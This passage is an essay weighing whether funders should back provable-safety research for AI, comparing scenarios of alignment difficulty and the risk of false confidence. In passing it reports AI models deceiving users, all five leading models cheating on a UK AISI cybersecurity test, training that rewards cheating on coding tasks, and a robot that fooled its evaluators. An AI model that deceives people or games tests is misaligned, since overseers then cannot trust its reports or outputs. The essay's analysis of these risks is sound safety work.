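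Suppose there is a 35% chance that alignment is moderately hard and a 10% chance that it is extremely hard. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point in the moderate case adds 0.0035 to the overall probability of success, while doing the same in the extreme case adds 0.001. Work aimed at the extreme case therefore has to raise the chance of success by three and a half times as much to be equally valuable, and progress there is probably slower.

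This is a good argument against demanding a guarantee that would hold against any conceivable AI. It is weaker against provable safety in general, which may do best when alignment is moderately difficult. Proofs could protect a power grid or a DNA synthesiser if AI systems can deceive their testers but people still have time to write and check good world models. They may fail along with other safety methods if a vastly superior intelligence is looking for gaps in those world models.

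Carlsmith doesn't recommend giving up on hard cases either. He finds it "disturbingly plausible" that alignment is extremely hard, and objects that many approaches amount to accepting death if it is. His list of intermediate goals that could make the rest of the problem easier includes a new ability to verify the safety of AI systems. But he is more interested in using AI to automate alignment research, which would compete for the same money.

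### If current methods will probably work

Provable safety is worth less as insurance when the empirical agendas are less likely to fail. In January 2026 Dalrymple lowered an estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. If those figures were the chance that the empirical agendas fail, an independent bet with a 5% chance of success would have had about a 2.25% chance of preventing extinction before the change and 0.3% after it, a drop of six-sevenths. A 0.3% chance of preventing extinction would still justify a lot of spending, but the stakes are equally high for every other grant that might prevent it, so they don't show that provable safety should be funded first.

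Dalrymple's view has changed more than once. Fourteen years ago Dalrymple was not worried about AI, believing that intelligent minds would naturally come to share good values. Then the champion Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo, a program that learned to play the board game Go, which suggested to Dalrymple that AI could develop dangerous strategic skill without any moral understanding. Dalrymple became optimistic again because of language models trained on human writing.

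Dalrymple still supports formal verification. In the dialogue with Vals, Dalrymple proposes trusting AI systems to mean well but not to avoid mistakes, and expects verification to help remove the remaining false statements and deceptions. Dalrymple also wants well-intentioned AI systems to rewrite all critical software in verified code, so that the software can withstand attacks by other AI systems.

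In this plan, provable safety complements trained models and is most useful if alignment largely succeeds. Suppose alignment has a 93.5% chance of success, success would still leave a 2% risk of disaster from mistakes or attacks, and verified software would remove a tenth of that risk. Verification would then prevent disaster with probability 0.935 × 0.02 × 0.1, or about 0.002, in addition to the 0.003 from its value as insurance. Someone who shares Dalrymple's optimism could reasonably fund the field mainly for this added benefit, and would then fund secure infrastructure rather than a gatekeeper for a deceptive frontier model.

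Gabriel Alfour, who has debated AI risk with Dalrymple several times, rejects this optimism. In their written dialogue, Dalrymple argues that recent models have grasped a general concept of goodness, even though they don't always act on it. Alfour replies that neither people nor models have discovered any such concept, and that people's moral judgement works in familiar situations but fails badly outside them. Alfour also finds that Claude regularly lies, and expects that giving it more power would go terribly.

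Dalrymple and Alfour also disagree about evidence. Dalrymple thinks people with more than a thousand hours of experience with language models can get a good sense of a new one in about two hours. Alfour believes that anyone who spends that many hours talking to models gradually adapts to them and becomes a worse judge. Alfour would give more weight to a record of how models acted in many real moral situations. That is the better standard for a funder, who has to justify a decision to people who haven't had the conversations. Dalrymple accepts that models still often try to deceive users, but blames instructions that treat the model as an adversary and training that rewards cheating on coding tasks.

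Alfour and Dalrymple have similar views on using AI in critical systems. Alfour wouldn't use today's models there, and Dalrymple would do so only if the models had to use formal verification tools. A funder can therefore support verified infrastructure without deciding which of them is right about AI's values.

Other researchers give reasons to expect harder problems later. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, said that scalable oversight had worked better than expected, but that much would start to break down once models far exceeded human ability. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is more optimistic, arguing that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure because AI has improved smoothly. Garriga-Alonso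 left a safety job because more speculative alignment research seemed pointless.

Evidence published since January also counts against treating the problem as nearly solved. UK AISI has found models becoming harder to monitor, and all five leading models in one of its cybersecurity tests cheated. These findings suggest that a funder should not base a whole portfolio on a 5–8% estimate, though they don't establish a particular probability of catastrophe. If a funder thinks the empirical agendas are equally likely to have a 6.5% or a 40% chance of failing, the chance that they fail and an independent 5% bet succeeds is about 0.012, halfway between the optimist's 0.003 and the pessimist's 0.02.

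### When a guarantee makes people overconfident

All these calculations assume that a failed research bet does no harm. Guest and colleagues describe several ways alignment work can give people a false sense of security. Each has a counterpart in provable safety, although they were not writing about mathematical guarantees in particular.

A system can appear safer than it is. In one example, people training a robot to grasp an object thought it had succeeded when it had only placed its hand between the object and the camera. A controller could likewise satisfy a flawed specification while doing something its operators would never accept. Methods that work on present systems can also fail on later ones. A successful guarantee for a power grid might persuade governments that they could soon get one for a general assistant. Companies may also engage in "safety-washing", safety work meant to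 look good, for example by advertising a valid proof of some trivial property as evidence that a product is safe.

Even an accurate estimate of the risk can lead to a harmful decision. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley. Suppose a developer would earn $10 billion by releasing a system and lose $50 billion in a catastrophe, while society would gain $100 billion or lose $10 trillion. The developer will release the system if the risk is below 20%, but release benefits society only if the risk is below 1%. At a risk of 30%, the developer holds the system back. If safety work provides a partial guarantee that cuts the risk to 5%, the developer releases the system, and society is worse off than before the risk was reduced, with an expected net loss of $400 billion.

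Regulators can prevent this by setting the acceptable level of risk themselves. Guest and colleagues suggest licences for risky systems, external auditors, and ways to withdraw or restrict a system after release. A proof's written assumptions should make it easier to audit than an ordinary safety test, but a confident customer may never read them.

Even uncommon overconfidence can cancel out a small benefit. Suppose provable safety adds 0.02 to the chance that something works, but has a 10% chance of producing a guarantee that is convincing and wrong. If one in five such guarantees led to a catastrophe that people would otherwise have avoided, the added chance of catastrophe would also be 0.02. Since much of the danger comes from the assumptions, funders should pay people to attack the world models and specifications as well as to produce more proofs.
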